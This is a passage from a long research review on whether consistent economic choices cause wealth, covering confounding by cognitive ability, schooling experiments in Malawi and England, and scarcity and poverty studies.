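Inattention is another possible cause. Employees who said they paid little attention to their benefits made more of both mistakes. Few of them said better choices would take too much time or effort. More said they regretted not paying attention, or that the choices were too hard no matter how much they tried. Leive and colleagues also offered a bonus for answering extra questions about benefits. Lower-income employees were more likely to attempt the questions and less likely to get them right, which counts against the idea that they choose worse because they don't try.

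Some people may prefer the dominated plan. Those who kept choosing it after seeing the graph were more willing to pay a higher premium to avoid thinking about money each time they needed care. If someone would give up $1,000 a year for that, her choice is dominated financially but not when her other preferences are counted.

A person who chooses differently when the same options are presented differently would be better evidence of incoherence. Leive and colleagues had every employee choose from both the table and the graph. Those who chose a dominated plan from the table but not from the graph were more likely to be in a dominated plan in real life. Their change of choice fits the definition of a framing effect, but the graph also showed what the plans would cost, so they may have learned something from it. Learning is a harder explanation to apply to Bhargava's finding that irrelevant details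 of the context changed people's choice of deductible, though those choices were hypothetical.

The change in employees' choices at the university also suggests that few of them had a fixed preference for the dominated plans. Only 8.4% chose the low-coverage plan in 2017, but just over half did by 2023. In between, the university added another tool for comparing plans and started to show the costs in graphs. It also raised the generous plan's premium the most, and many employees presumably came and went, so the improvement wasn't necessarily due to better information.

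Misunderstanding is at least as good an explanation for most of these losses as incoherent preferences. An employee who misunderstands her deductible will pay for the wrong plan every year, as reliably as the candidate with circular preferences pays the dean. Explaining the deductible to her could end the loss without changing what she wants.

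## Adjusting for cognitive ability and education

Cognitive ability could account for the link between consistent choices and wealth. An employee who can work out that a low deductible will cost her money probably did well at school and earns a good salary, and she may also be good at the budget problems used in experiments. Researchers usually try to remove this confounding by adding a test score and years of education to a regression, but these controls can remove too little or too much of the link.

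### Why a noisy test leaves bias

Suppose half the people in a town reason well. They have more savings and choose more consistently than the other half, but among people who reason equally well, consistency is unrelated to savings. A regression that controls for ability compares people within each half, so the link between consistency and savings disappears. Now suppose the researcher's test puts one person in four in the wrong half. Her "able" group then includes some weak reasoners, who have less savings and choose less consistently than the rest, so consistent people in that group still have more savings on average.

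The leftover link is easy to calculate. Suppose one standard deviation more ability raises an outcome by $a$ standard deviations. Consistency has no effect of its own but correlates with ability at $r$, and the ability test has reliability $\rho$. The regression will give consistency a coefficient of

$$\frac{ar(1-\rho)}{1-\rho r^2}.$$

If $a$ and $r$ are both 0.4, the false coefficient depends on the test as follows:

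| Reliability of the ability test | False coefficient on consistency |
|---|---|
| No test | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 |

A test with a reliability of 0.5 therefore removes slightly less than half of the bias. A larger sample doesn't remove the rest, and it makes the false result look more certain. With about 1,000 people, a study would have an 80% chance of finding the false 0.09 statistically significant.

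Many ability tests use Raven's matrices, in which people pick the missing piece of a pattern. Willadsen, Zaccagni and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of cognitive ability and choice inconsistency*, cite a retest reliability of 0.76 for a 14-question version and about 0.81 for the Cognitive Reflection Test. But a test with repeatable scores can still measure general ability poorly. Willadsen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.30 between the reflection test and a matrix test among more than 2,200 Danish adults.

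If the matrix test has a reliability of 0.8, only about 11% of the variation in reflection scores comes from the ability that the matrices measure. The reflection test is therefore no better as a control for that ability than a test with a reliability of 0.11. Adding it to the example would lower the false coefficient by 9%, from 0.16 to about 0.145. In the Dutch study, adding the reflection test lowered the coefficient on consistency by 13%. We'd expect about that small a reduction even if reasoning ability explained the whole link between consistency and wealth.

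### Why a control can remove too much

Consistent teenagers may choose better courses and so earn more as adults. Suppose being one standard deviation more consistent adds £10,000 to a person's savings, and £4,000 of that comes from choosing a better course. A researcher who adjusts for education will find an effect of only £6,000, because she has removed part of what she wanted to measure. But if schooling makes people more consistent and also makes them richer in other ways, she is right to adjust. If she tests people only once, in middle age, she can't tell whether the consistency or the schooling came first.

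Ability may also affect outcomes by improving people's decisions. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zwilling and co-authors in which training in basic cognitive abilities improved decision-making competence more than practice at processing visual information did. Adjusting for ability would still do no harm if researchers could measure consistency perfectly, because they could compare equally able people who differed in consistency. When the score is noisy, the adjustment removes some of the true differences in consistency but none of the noise.

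Adjusting for ability can badly distort the results when consistency is measured with noise and the two are closely related. In the Pittsburgh data, decision-making competence and an intelligence test correlated at 0.61, or roughly 0.75 after correcting both for noise. Suppose true consistency and ability correlate at 0.75, consistency raises an outcome by 0.4 standard deviations, and ability affects the outcome only by making people more consistent. A consistency score with a reliability of 0.5 would have a coefficient of 0.28 without ability in the regression. Adding a perfect measure of ability would reduce the score's coefficient to 0.17 and give ability a coefficient of 0.21. A researcher would conclude that ability matters more, even though it affects the outcome only through consistency.

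When a regression includes two related measures, the more reliable one tends to show the stronger association with the outcome. This puts experimental consistency scores, which have a reliability of perhaps 0.5 to 0.7, at a disadvantage against a good matrix test. Supermarket scores, which Chen and colleagues found unrelated to experimental ones, are at a much greater disadvantage.

### Is competence just intelligence?

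If decision-making competence and intelligence were the same thing, no regression could separate their effects. Blacksmith and co-authors come close to saying they are the same in *General mental ability and decision-making competence* (2019), whose subtitle calls them "theoretically distinct but empirically redundant". Bates reached a similar conclusion in *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, where he tested twins on intelligence and on *cognitive rationality*, which means approaching problems carefully instead of leaping to conclusions. In the best-fitting model, rationality was entirely a part of general ability. But PsyPost's *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* notes that different tests, especially ones with more problems, could change the result.

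Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, found that the two were more distinct. They gave 331 people aged 18 to 35 ten tests of reasoning, memory and attention, and four tests of rational thinking. They then estimated what the tests in each set had in common, which largely removes the noise in any single test. Rationality and intelligence correlated at 0.54, and a model that treated them as identical fitted the data much worse. After removing everything the rationality tests shared with the intelligence tests, the researchers found that the rationality tests still had something in common with each other.

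This common element may be quite narrow. People who did well on three of the rationality tests tended to do worse on the fourth, so Burgoyne and colleagues left it out. Of the remaining three, one was so hard that the average score was 0.74 out of 10. In the other two, participants read about a person who fits a stereotype and judge which of two statements about the person is more likely. In one, Linda sounds like a feminist, and participants judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Anyone who picks the longer description has incoherent beliefs, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Burgoyne and colleagues accept that the shared question format may have made the rationality tests look more closely related than they are. Participants never chose between goods or gambles in any of the tests, so the study can't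 show whether consistent choice is separate from intelligence.

Stanovich, West and Toplak argue in *The Rationality Quotient* that rationality is a separate trait from intelligence. Intelligence tests measure how well people think when they try, but good decisions also depend on whether people stop to think. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of only 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning.

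It also reports that framing effects are largely unrelated to intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. In the competence battery, everyone sees both versions, so an able person may score well by remembering her earlier answer and repeating it. She will rarely get that chance in ordinary life, where a doctor, for example, gives her either the success rate or the failure rate. Part of the link between ability and resistance to framing may therefore come from skill at noticing what the test is about.

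Some other evidence gives less support to the idea of a separate trait. Burgoyne and colleagues report that Stanovich, West and Toplak's own battery of 20 subtests correlated at 0.695 with a short test of vocabulary and analogies. They also cite a study in which people's inclination to think carefully explained only 3% of the variation in rationality after adjusting for college entrance test scores.

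The disagreement seems to depend largely on which tasks researchers use. A correlation of 0.7 to 0.75 with intelligence leaves about half the variation in scores on a broad battery unexplained. Some of that unexplained variation probably matters, since the 2007 link between competence and bad outcomes remained after adjustment for an intelligence test. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues add that older people are worse at applying decision rules but better at ignoring sunk costs. A single ability that declines with age can't easily explain both findings, though neither task tests consistency.

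### Ability and random error

People with lower test scores make more random errors, which researchers can mistake for a difference in preferences. Suppose two people each make ten choices between a safe and a risky gamble. Both prefer the safe one in two of the ten, but the first person errs 5% of the time and the second 20%. On average, the first will choose the safe gamble 2.3 times and the second 3.2 times, so the second looks more cautious. If the experimenter changes the prizes so that both prefer the safe gamble in eight of the ten choices, the averages become 7.7 and 6.8, and the second person looks bolder.

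In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) gave a large sample of Danish adults different sets of choices. Less able people appeared more averse to risk with one set and less averse with another. In an earlier version of the paper, ability had no significant relation to risk aversion once the analysis allowed for some people choosing more randomly than others. Ability was instead related to how randomly people chose.

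Willadsen and colleagues analysed the same adults along with 686 children. Some of the children's choices were between tokens now and more tokens in four weeks. Assuming a child always wants more tokens, he is inconsistent if he will wait for one reward but not for a larger one. Children and adults with lower scores on either ability test were more likely to make inconsistent choices, and the pattern held from age 9 to 80. A preprint, *Cognitive ability affects the coherence between preference estimates*, similarly found that different measures of a person's preferences agree better when the person has higher cognitive ability. It suggests that people with lower ability use simpler strategies or understand the word "risk" differently.

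Ability also predicts people's behaviour outside experiments. In a 2009 study of trainee truck drivers, Burks and co-authors found that those with better test scores were more patient, more willing to take calculated risks, and more likely to stay in a job that had a penalty for leaving early. The finding about risk may partly reflect random error, as in the Danish data. The finding about jobs is harder to explain that way. It shows that ability can be related to both experimental choices and real outcomes in the same people, as a confounder would be.

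Agarwal and Mazumder (2013) linked test scores to credit records in *Cognitive Abilities and Household Financial Decision Making*. People with higher maths scores made fewer mistakes with credit card balance transfers and home loan applications, while scores on the rest of the test generally didn't predict these mistakes. A regression that controls for overall ability or years of education could therefore miss much of the relevant skill.

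### Where ability and consistency come apart

People with higher cognitive ability may not be much more consistent than others once researchers separate consistency from other features of a good choice. In *On the relation between rationality and consistency*, Caliari (2026) argues that these other features may explain the positive correlations between ability and consistency in earlier studies. In his experiment, less sophisticated people often followed simple rules, which made their choices consistent, while more sophisticated people consciously randomised and so looked inconsistent.

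Some earlier results fit this argument. In the Dutch experiment, the gap in scores between people with high and low education more than doubled when the score also penalised dominated gambles. In Chen and colleagues' study, customers who reasoned well chose fewer dominated gambles. If ability mainly relates to avoiding dominated choices, it can explain less of the link between plain consistency and wealth, but plain consistency is also less likely to be a sign of good decision-making in general.

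Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, measured 256 people's cognitive ability with 12 Raven questions and their consistency with 25 budget decisions. They scored consistency with the stricter method, which penalises dominated gambles, and report that the two traits were only mildly correlated. The participants then played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who cooperate earn 48 units each per round and two who don't earn 25 each. Each person played only against others from the same quarter of the consistency scores. The top quarter cooperated about 21 percentage points more often than the rest and earned about 5 units more per round.

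Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues think that consistency helps people carry out a plan, while intelligence helps them keep track of where they are in it. To test this, they estimated how often each player departed from a strategy such as copying the partner's last move. In the second half of the session, the most consistent quarter of players chose an action that didn't fit their strategy 2.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the others. But they also lost track of their strategy less often, 1.8% of the time compared with 3.8%, so the two skills are less distinct than the theory suggests.

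The difference in earnings is weak evidence that consistency itself raises earnings. The regression behind it doesn't control for Raven scores, and the top quarter was probably somewhat better at reasoning too. Consistent players also had consistent partners, so part of their earnings came from their partners' behaviour. Mixing the groups at random would have shown whether a consistent person earns more with the same partners.

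### How much is left for inconsistency

In the Dutch wealth regression, consistency accounts for about 1% of the variation that remains after the other adjustments, which is a correlation of about 0.1. Ability could explain all of this if it had a correlation of about 0.32 with both consistency and wealth among households with the same income, education and other characteristics. If its correlation with wealth were instead 0.15, it would explain just under half. The Dutch study didn't include a good ability test, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth. A reasonable guess is that around half of the link would remain after properly controlling for ability, but the share could be anywhere from none to nearly all.

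Inconsistency probably explains less of the link between scores on decision-making competence batteries and bad outcomes than it seems to, because most of the tasks don't test for inconsistency and the scores correlate strongly with intelligence.

Better ability tests would improve these estimates. Researchers could give people two different reasoning tests and use one to correct for the noise in the other. Family background could still bias the results, and comparing twins would partly remove its influence. Twins raised together share parents and a childhood home, so these can't explain why the more consistent twin is richer. But the differences between twins are small, which makes noise a bigger problem. If the consistency score has a reliability of 0.6 and the twins' true consistency correlates at 0.5, more than half the variation in the differences between their scores is noise.

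An experiment that made some people more consistent without changing their ability or education would be much more convincing. For example, a bank could give a random half of its customers a tool that points out contradictions in their financial choices. But if the tool raised consistency by 0.2 standard deviations and the whole Dutch link were causal, wealth would rise by only about 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting that would take roughly 39,000 people in each group. Late fees and dominated choices would probably respond more strongly, so a smaller experiment could use those. Schooling reforms have affected far more people than any experiment could, but an extra year at school also changes people's knowledge, qualifications and the jobs they can get.

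## Testing whether schooling makes choices more consistent

Economists have used a randomised trial in Malawi and a change in English law to test whether education makes people's choices more consistent. The girls in the Malawi trial became more consistent, but the English study found no effect.

### Lotteries and birthdays

*Does education improve financial outcomes?* (Gray, Montagnoli and Moro, 2017) shows why simple comparisons mislead with the example of two people who differ only in patience. The patient one stays at school longer and also saves more as an adult, so schooling seems to raise savings even if it has no effect. Random assignment solves this problem because, if a lottery decides which classrooms get help with school fees, patient girls, clever girls and girls from richer families are all equally likely to be in either group. Any later difference too large to be due to chance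 must come from the help. But comparing the groups measures the effect of the help as a whole, and money for fees can change a girl's life in ways other than through lessons.

A schooling reform can create a similar comparison by accident. In September 1972, England raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born from 1 September 1957 onward, so a boy born on that date had to stay in school a year longer than a boy born the day before. According to *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income*, the comparison is plausible because parents couldn't have anticipated the change when they conceived their children.

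Too few people are born on any one day for a useful study, so researchers include people born months or years from the cut-off. They fit one trend line to those born before it and another to those born after it, then measure the jump between the lines at the cut-off. This method, *regression discontinuity*, assumes that there would have been no jump without the reform. The English school year complicates this because it also starts on 1 September, so a boy born that day is among the oldest in his class, while a boy born the day before is among the youngest in his.

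The jump also understates what the extra year did for those who had to take it, because most teenagers would have stayed anyway. Before the reform, close to 25% left at 15, according to IZA World of Labor's *How effective is compulsory schooling as a policy instrument?* The effect on the people whose schooling changed is

$$\frac{\text{jump in the average outcome}}{\text{share of people whose schooling changed}}.$$

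If the reform kept a quarter of people in school and the average consistency score jumps by 1 point, the scores of those it kept in school rose by an average of 4 points. The estimate applies only to these people, whom economists call *compliers*, so it doesn't measure the effect of another year of school on someone who was going to university anyway.

### A year of school fees in Malawi

Primary school is free in Malawi, but secondary schools charge tuition. In *The Role of Education Interventions in Improving Economic Rationality* (2018), Kim, Choi, Kim and Pop-Eleches studied a programme that paid girls' fees for one year and gave them a small monthly allowance, provided they stayed in school. The support was worth about $70 per girl, when income per head was about $306 a year. The researchers assigned it randomly by classroom, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on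 Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*. Their analysis of decision-making covers 2,812 girls from 83 classrooms, who were in ninth or tenth grade in 2012.

In experiments four years later, the girls divided money between risky payments and between earlier and later ones. The researchers scored how well these choices fitted GARP. By May 2016, around the time of the follow-up survey, they had listed the CCEI and other GARP indices among their main outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economists' trials. This makes it less likely that they picked the measure because it gave a good result.

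Among girls who had been in ninth grade, support raised consistency by 3.3 percentage points in choices about risk and 3.1 points in choices about time, each about 4% of the comparison group's score. If the girls' scores were as spread out as the Dutch participants' CCEI scores, 3.3 points would be about a quarter of a standard deviation. J-PAL reports no effect among girls who had been in tenth grade.

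Changes in the girls' preferences, cognitive abilities and personality explained only about a third of the gain. Adjusting for these changes helps show how the support worked. Unlike in the wealth regressions, the adjustment isn't needed to account for some people being cleverer to begin with, since random assignment makes such a difference between the groups unlikely. It probably understates the role of cognitive ability, because a noisy test misses part of any improvement.

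Surprisingly, consistency rose even though the support didn't change the total number of years that girls spent in school. With the support, ninth graders missed fewer days, were 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out in the short term, and were 14.1 points more likely to pass the national exam at the end of tenth grade. If education made them more consistent, it apparently did so through better attendance and more study.

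The tenth graders also received money, but their consistency didn't improve, which is some evidence against the money itself having caused the ninth graders' gain. *Can Financial Education Support Increase Economic Rationality?*, a conference abstract on the trial, reports an increase in the exam pass rate of 12.9 points for ninth graders and 4.6 for tenth graders. Consistency rose in the grade where schooling improved more, as we'd expect if education was responsible, but a comparison of only two grades is weak evidence.

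Schooling may also have improved something narrower than "economic rationality". More time in class may only have made the girls better at unfamiliar exercises with numbers, and Chen and colleagues found no link between how consistent people's choices were in experiments and how consistent they were in supermarkets.

### The English school-leaving age

*Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality* (Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce, 2019) reports a survey of 2,700 people born within three years of the September 1957 cut-off. Participants made 25 choices about risk, with money at stake. The reform had raised their education, qualifications and income, but Banks and colleagues found no effect on the quality of participants' decisions.

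This could mean that schooling doesn't affect consistency, or that the study was too small to detect the effect. A rough calculation supports the second explanation. If the scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, as in the Dutch experiment, then with 2,700 people and a separate trend line on each side of the cut-off, the 95% margin of error on the jump would be about 2 points either way. But the reform changed schooling for only about a quarter of people, so the margin on schooling's effect for them would be about 8 points either way.

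If the extra year had raised the compliers' scores by 3.3 points, as in Malawi, the average would have jumped by only 0.8 points. A study this size would detect a jump that small about one time in eight. A study would need roughly 31,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The Malawi estimate is more precise because the support went to everyone in the chosen classrooms. If half the girls were ninth graders, and scores within a classroom were slightly correlated (0.05), the 95% confidence interval for the 3.3-point gain would run from about 1 to 5.5 points. The English result is compatible with every value in that range. These intervals are estimates from the sample sizes, and the real ones could be narrower, particularly if the researchers used simpler trends. Unless they are much narrower, the two studies don't contradict each other.

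### Why the effects might really differ

The researchers tested the Malawian girls four years after the support, but the English participants had left school decades earlier. An early advantage may fade as everyone else gets practice with money. But some effects of schooling seem to last. Gray and colleagues cite a study of people late in life that found evidence that an earlier English reform, which raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, improved their cognitive abilities.

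Another possibility is that education helps more where people have less of it, though a difference in the quality of earlier schooling is more plausible than a difference in the number of years. Although only 21.4% of Malawian women aged 20 to 24 had any secondary education in 2015–16, the trial compared girls who were all in secondary school already. They had completed at least eight years, not many fewer than the ten or so that an English 15-year-old had completed.

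The two policies also affected different kinds of students. The Malawian programme helped girls stay in schools they had already chosen to attend, while the English law kept teenagers in school who would otherwise have left. A reluctant student may learn less from the same lessons. *Life-cycle health effects of compulsory schooling* reports that researchers have similarly attributed the different health effects of England's 1947 and 1972 reforms to the different groups they affected.

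Finally, the Malawi result could be partly luck. Even if the estimated effect on tenth graders was exactly zero, the gap between the grades would be only about two standard errors on the assumptions above. The gains were similar in both experiments, but the same girls took part in both, so the results are not independent evidence. The best guess from the trial is a modest positive effect, but it needs a replication, ideally one that tests people again after ten or twenty years.

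### Savings, caution and patience

Other studies of reforms measure financial behaviour or personality instead of consistency. Gray and colleagues used British household surveys from 1991 to 2014 to study both English reforms. In ordinary regressions, people with more education were more likely to save and had more investment income, even after many adjustments. Most of these differences disappeared in comparisons at the cut-off dates. Women affected by the 1947 reform were more likely to save, and to do so regularly, but they didn't save significantly more money. The 1972 reform had no such effect.

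Gray and colleagues suggest that ability, family background and patience explain much of the correlation between education and financial behaviour. The same factors may also help explain why people with more education score higher on consistency. The 1947 results deserve more weight than the 1972 ones, because the earlier reform affected about half of its age group. Gray and colleagues also cite a study of American school-leaving laws by Cole and co-authors, who found that education did affect investment income, bankruptcy and late loan payments. The evidence on financial behaviour is therefore mixed.

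Schooling may also change what people want. *Does Education Affect Risk Aversion?* (Jung, 2014) found that the extra year of schooling after 1972 made people more averse to risk, whereas Banks and colleagues found no effect on risky choices. *The Effect of Compulsory Education on Non-Cognitive Skills* (Entorf and Dohmen, 2025) studied five reforms in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana and Vietnam. People who had to stay in school longer were more likely to consider alternatives and consequences when making decisions. They were also less patient, less persistent and less willing to take risks.

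None of these traits is the same as consistency, but caution can affect the score, because someone who avoids all risk by holding equal points in both accounts can't violate GARP. If schooling makes people more cautious, their scores may rise without their judgement improving. In Malawi, the adjustment for preferences should have removed some of this effect.

### Training people directly

A training course can target decision-making more narrowly than a year of school does. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, researchers trained 290 graduate students to resist *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The students solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without knowing it was a test. Those who solved it after the training were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution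 than those who solved it before. This is encouraging evidence that a lesson can carry over to a new setting, but a person can be free of confirmation bias and still have circular preferences.

The cognitive-training experiment by Zwilling and co-authors, *Enhanced decision-making through multimodal training*, lasted longer, at 16 weeks. It enrolled 160 healthy adults in programmes that drew on mental exercises, mindfulness and physical fitness. It measured success by decision-making competence, which mostly reflects skills other than consistency.

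Nielsen and Rehbeck came closest to training consistency directly when they let people revise choices that broke rules they had endorsed. But correcting a contradiction that an experimenter has pointed out is much easier than avoiding the next one without help. The experiment also wasn't designed to test whether anyone became better off.

### Why a reform can't isolate consistency

Even a large and lasting rise in consistency wouldn't show that consistency improves people's lives. It is tempting to combine the two steps by using a reform as an instrument. A researcher would estimate the effect of one point of consistency on savings as

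$$\frac{\text{change in savings caused by the reform}}{\text{change in consistency caused by the reform}}.$$

If a reform raised average savings by £2,000 and consistency by 2 points, the formula would give an effect of £1,000 per point. That estimate is correct only if the reform affected savings entirely through consistency. If £1,800 of the extra savings came from better jobs, the true effect would be £100 per point.

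Schooling reforms fail this condition badly. In *Compulsory Education, Life Trajectories, and Intergenerational Mobility*, de la Fuente Stevens (2026) found that longer compulsory schooling in Mexico led people to have fewer children, made them more likely to have a job, and moved workers from agriculture into more productive industries. All of these can change a family's savings even if nobody's choices become more consistent. The English reform also affected the next generation. In *When Does Parental Education Impact Child Outcomes?*, Dickson, Gregg and Robinson found that children whose parents had to stay at school got results about 0.1 standard deviations higher.

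The problem is clearest in the English consistency study, where income rose but Banks and colleagues detected no change in consistency. If consistency truly didn't change, the extra income must have come from something else, and the formula would divide by zero. The income gain is also disputed. *The Wage Returns to Education over the Life-Cycle* (2015) estimates a wage return for men of at best zero with the standard cut-off method, but 7% over a lifetime after a correction.

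Following the Malawian girls for longer wouldn't solve this either. Researchers interviewed them by phone in 2017 and 2019 about work, training and marriage, and offered free vitamins to see which girls would collect them. These surveys can show whether the support improved the girls' lives, but not whether more consistent choices were the reason. A girl who passes her exams may get a better job because of the certificate, however consistently she chooses. Kim was appropriately cautious when he told D'angelo (2018), in *Education improves economic rationality, study finds*, that better decisions were "potentially additional benefits" of education.

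### A trial that could supply the missing step

If researchers trained a random half of a bank's customers to make more consistent choices, the training should change as little else as possible. Both groups could practise the same budget problems for the same amount of time, but only the trained group would get feedback on contradictory choices. A year later, both groups would take a different consistency test, to check whether the training had improved more than skill at the budget problems.

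The bank's records would then show who made costly mistakes. The researchers would also need to test numeracy and financial knowledge, because feedback might improve those too. If consistency alone had changed and the trained group made fewer costly mistakes, consistency would be the most plausible cause. The researchers could also vary the number of training sessions at random and check whether customers who gained more consistency avoided more losses, as they should if consistency is the cause.

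Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi warn that conventional measures can misjudge whether an intervention has improved people's financial decisions. For example, a course that persuades everyone to save more may look successful even if some of them needed the money now. Counting dominated choices avoids most of this difficulty. If training reduced the share of customers making one from 40% to 37%, a trial would need about 4,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, far fewer than it would need to detect differences in wealth. No published trial appears to have tracked whether a change in people's consistency leads to a change in what they lose.

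## Testing whether poverty makes choices less consistent

Poverty could cause inconsistent choices instead of resulting from them. In that case, the Dutch households whose financial managers chose consistently may be richer partly because having money makes people more consistent. Making people more consistent would then raise their wealth by less than the correlation between consistency and wealth implies. Researchers have compared how people reason and decide when they have more money and when they have less, but few have measured how consistent their choices are.

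### The scarcity hypothesis

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that being poor uses up attention. They define scarcity as "having less than you feel you need", which can apply to time as well as money. A mother who can't afford both the electricity bill and a car repair keeps thinking about them while she fills in a school form. People can think about only so much at once, so she has less attention left for the form and may make mistakes. On this view, her circumstances cause the mistakes, and a richer person in her position would make them too.

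Mullainathan and Shafir's hypothesis doesn't clearly predict that poor people choose less consistently. They think scarcity makes people concentrate on whatever they lack and neglect other things. A poor mother may know the price of everything in her shopping basket, so her grocery purchases could be more consistent than a rich person's. But her choice of pension fund, which she makes in a hurry, could be less consistent.

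Studies of poverty have measured cognitive test scores, preferences and consistency, and a change in one needn't mean a change in the others. Suppose a man with rent due on Friday takes $400 today over $420 next month, but after payday he would rather wait for the $420. He looks more impatient before payday, but his choices within each week can still fit a single ranking of the options. He might also be too worried to do well on a reasoning test and still know which payment he wants.

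### Small budgets in games

In 2012 Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir published five experiments in *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*. They made people "rich" or "poor" within a game by randomly giving them more or less of something they needed, such as guesses, shots or time. Some players could also borrow more of it at high interest. Because the assignment was random, differences in ability or upbringing can't explain the results.

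The five original experiments had between 56 and 143 participants each. In *An exercise in self-replication*, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir (2019) repeated all of them with roughly 900 to 1,400 participants each.

| Result | Original, poor and rich | Replication, poor and rich |
|---|---|---|
| Share of budget borrowed, shooting game | 24% and 2% | 20% and 3% |
| Share of budget borrowed, first quiz game | 22% and 8% | 29% and 8% |
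| Share of budget borrowed, second quiz game | 27% and 3% | 26% and 7% |
| Points per shot, players who couldn't borrow | 2.31 and 1.67 | 2.42 and 1.91 |
| Score on a concentration test after a word game | 45.1 and 52.9 | 44.1 and 42.0 |

Poor players borrowed too much, since they did worse when they could borrow than when they couldn't. They also took more care, spending about 35% longer aiming the first shot of each level in the replication.

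The replication gave less support to the explanation for the borrowing. Shah and colleagues argued that players borrowed because they concentrated on the current round and neglected later ones. In the original shooting game, poor players who aimed for longer did borrow more shots afterwards (a correlation of 0.34), but in the replication the correlation was −0.01. The replication also reversed the original finding that scarcity tires people out, perhaps because rich players had more guesses to make and so did more work. Of the 13 original analyses, nine replicated, two gave a much weaker result in the same direction, and two did not replicate.

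These games show that scarcity can cause people to borrow too much, but a player who does so in every round may be perfectly consistent. The results for aiming and points per shot are evidence that people use a resource more efficiently when they have little of it.

### The shopping mall and the sugarcane harvest

In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues tested whether money worries lower people's cognitive test scores. They asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall how they would handle financial problems such as a car repair, which cost $150 for some and $1,500 for others. While thinking about each problem, the shoppers solved Raven's matrices and took a test of *cognitive control*, which required them to resist their first impulse.

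Shoppers above and below the median income did about equally well with the cheap repair. With the expensive one, the poorer group did much worse, while the richer group's scores barely changed. Mani and colleagues found this pattern in three experiments with about 100 people each, even when they paid for correct answers. The effects were 0.88 to 0.94 standard deviations, which they equate to about 13 IQ points. But the median household income was about $70,000, so many people in the poorer group weren't poor by most definitions.

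Mani and colleagues then tested each of 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, before and after the annual harvest that provides most of their income.

| | Before harvest | After harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Had pawned belongings in the last 15 days | 78% | 4% |
| Had a loan outstanding | 99% | 13% |
| Raven's score out of 10 | 4.35 | 5.45 |
| Time taken on the cognitive control test | 146 seconds | 132 seconds |
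| Errors on the cognitive control test | 5.93 | 5.16 |

The season can't easily explain the difference, because sugar mills spread the harvests over several months, so some farmers had already harvested while others were still waiting. Hard work and worry about the crop are also unlikely explanations, because the results were similar for 316 farmers who had already cut their cane at the first test but had not yet been paid. In an earlier pilot, farmers spent about as much on food before the harvest as after it, so hunger probably wasn't responsible either.

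### The dispute over the test scores

Wicherts and Zand Scholten (2013), in *Comment on "Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function"*, object that splitting shoppers at the median income discards information. When they used each shopper's actual income, the effect of the expensive repair on Raven's scores no longer depended significantly on income in any of the three main experiments. But the estimates were all in the same direction, and combining the three test statistics gives a result that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. In their *Response to Comment on "Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function"* (2013), Mani and colleagues likewise say that the pattern is reliable across the experiments when they use actual incomes.

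It is less clear that money worries caused the pattern. Mani and colleagues also gave shoppers non-financial problems with the same numbers, and found no significant difference between rich and poor. Wicherts and Zand Scholten point out that the estimate in this experiment was about as large as those in the other experiments. The experiment had only 39 participants, so the lack of significance is weak evidence of no difference.

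The cognitive control test may also have been too easy. Its designers meant it for children, and more than half of the richer shoppers got at least 11 of the 12 items right. If thinking about the expensive repair had slightly impaired an able shopper's cognitive control, the test might not have detected it. Mani and colleagues reply that this ceiling effect doesn't appear to drive their results.

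The farmers took the tests twice, and people usually do better the second time. Mani and colleagues tested another 100 randomly chosen farmers only after the harvest, and they did about as well on Raven's as the farmers taking it again. Wicherts and Zand Scholten find the lack of a practice effect surprising, but the comparison included enough farmers that a practice effect as large as the 1.1-point gain would probably have been detected. The harvest result is therefore fairly good evidence that being short of money lowers test scores, though we can't tell from one study in one region how general the effect is.

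Even a large fall in test scores might have little effect on consistency. Mani and colleagues put the harvest effect at three-quarters of the mall effect, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Nobody measured the farmers' consistency, but suppose it correlates at 0.3 with reasoning scores, and only because better reasoning makes choices more consistent. The farmers' consistency would then be about 0.2 standard deviations lower before the harvest than after. If their CCEI scores were as spread out as those in the Dutch experiment, that would be a difference of 2.7 points.

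### How much scarcity research replicates

O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review*, tried to replicate 20 online studies from papers that cited the 2012 experiments. They used samples two and a half times as large as the originals, and four of the 20 gave significant results.

Their *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022) withdrew one failed replication because its materials differed from the original's. It also noted that two of the 20 original results had never been significant. Shah, Mullainathan, Shafir and a co-author argued in a published rebuttal that the audit mischaracterised the field. Even allowing for these points, most of the findings failed to replicate.

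In three of the four successes, researchers reminded people of a financial constraint and then asked them to make a financial or consumer decision. O'Donnell and colleagues conclude that feeling poor may affect such decisions, but that reminders of scarcity have little effect on cognitive ability. They didn't test real poverty. Reading about a lack of money for a few minutes is very different from pawning belongings, so the failures cast more doubt on the mall experiments than on the harvest study.

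### Before and after payday

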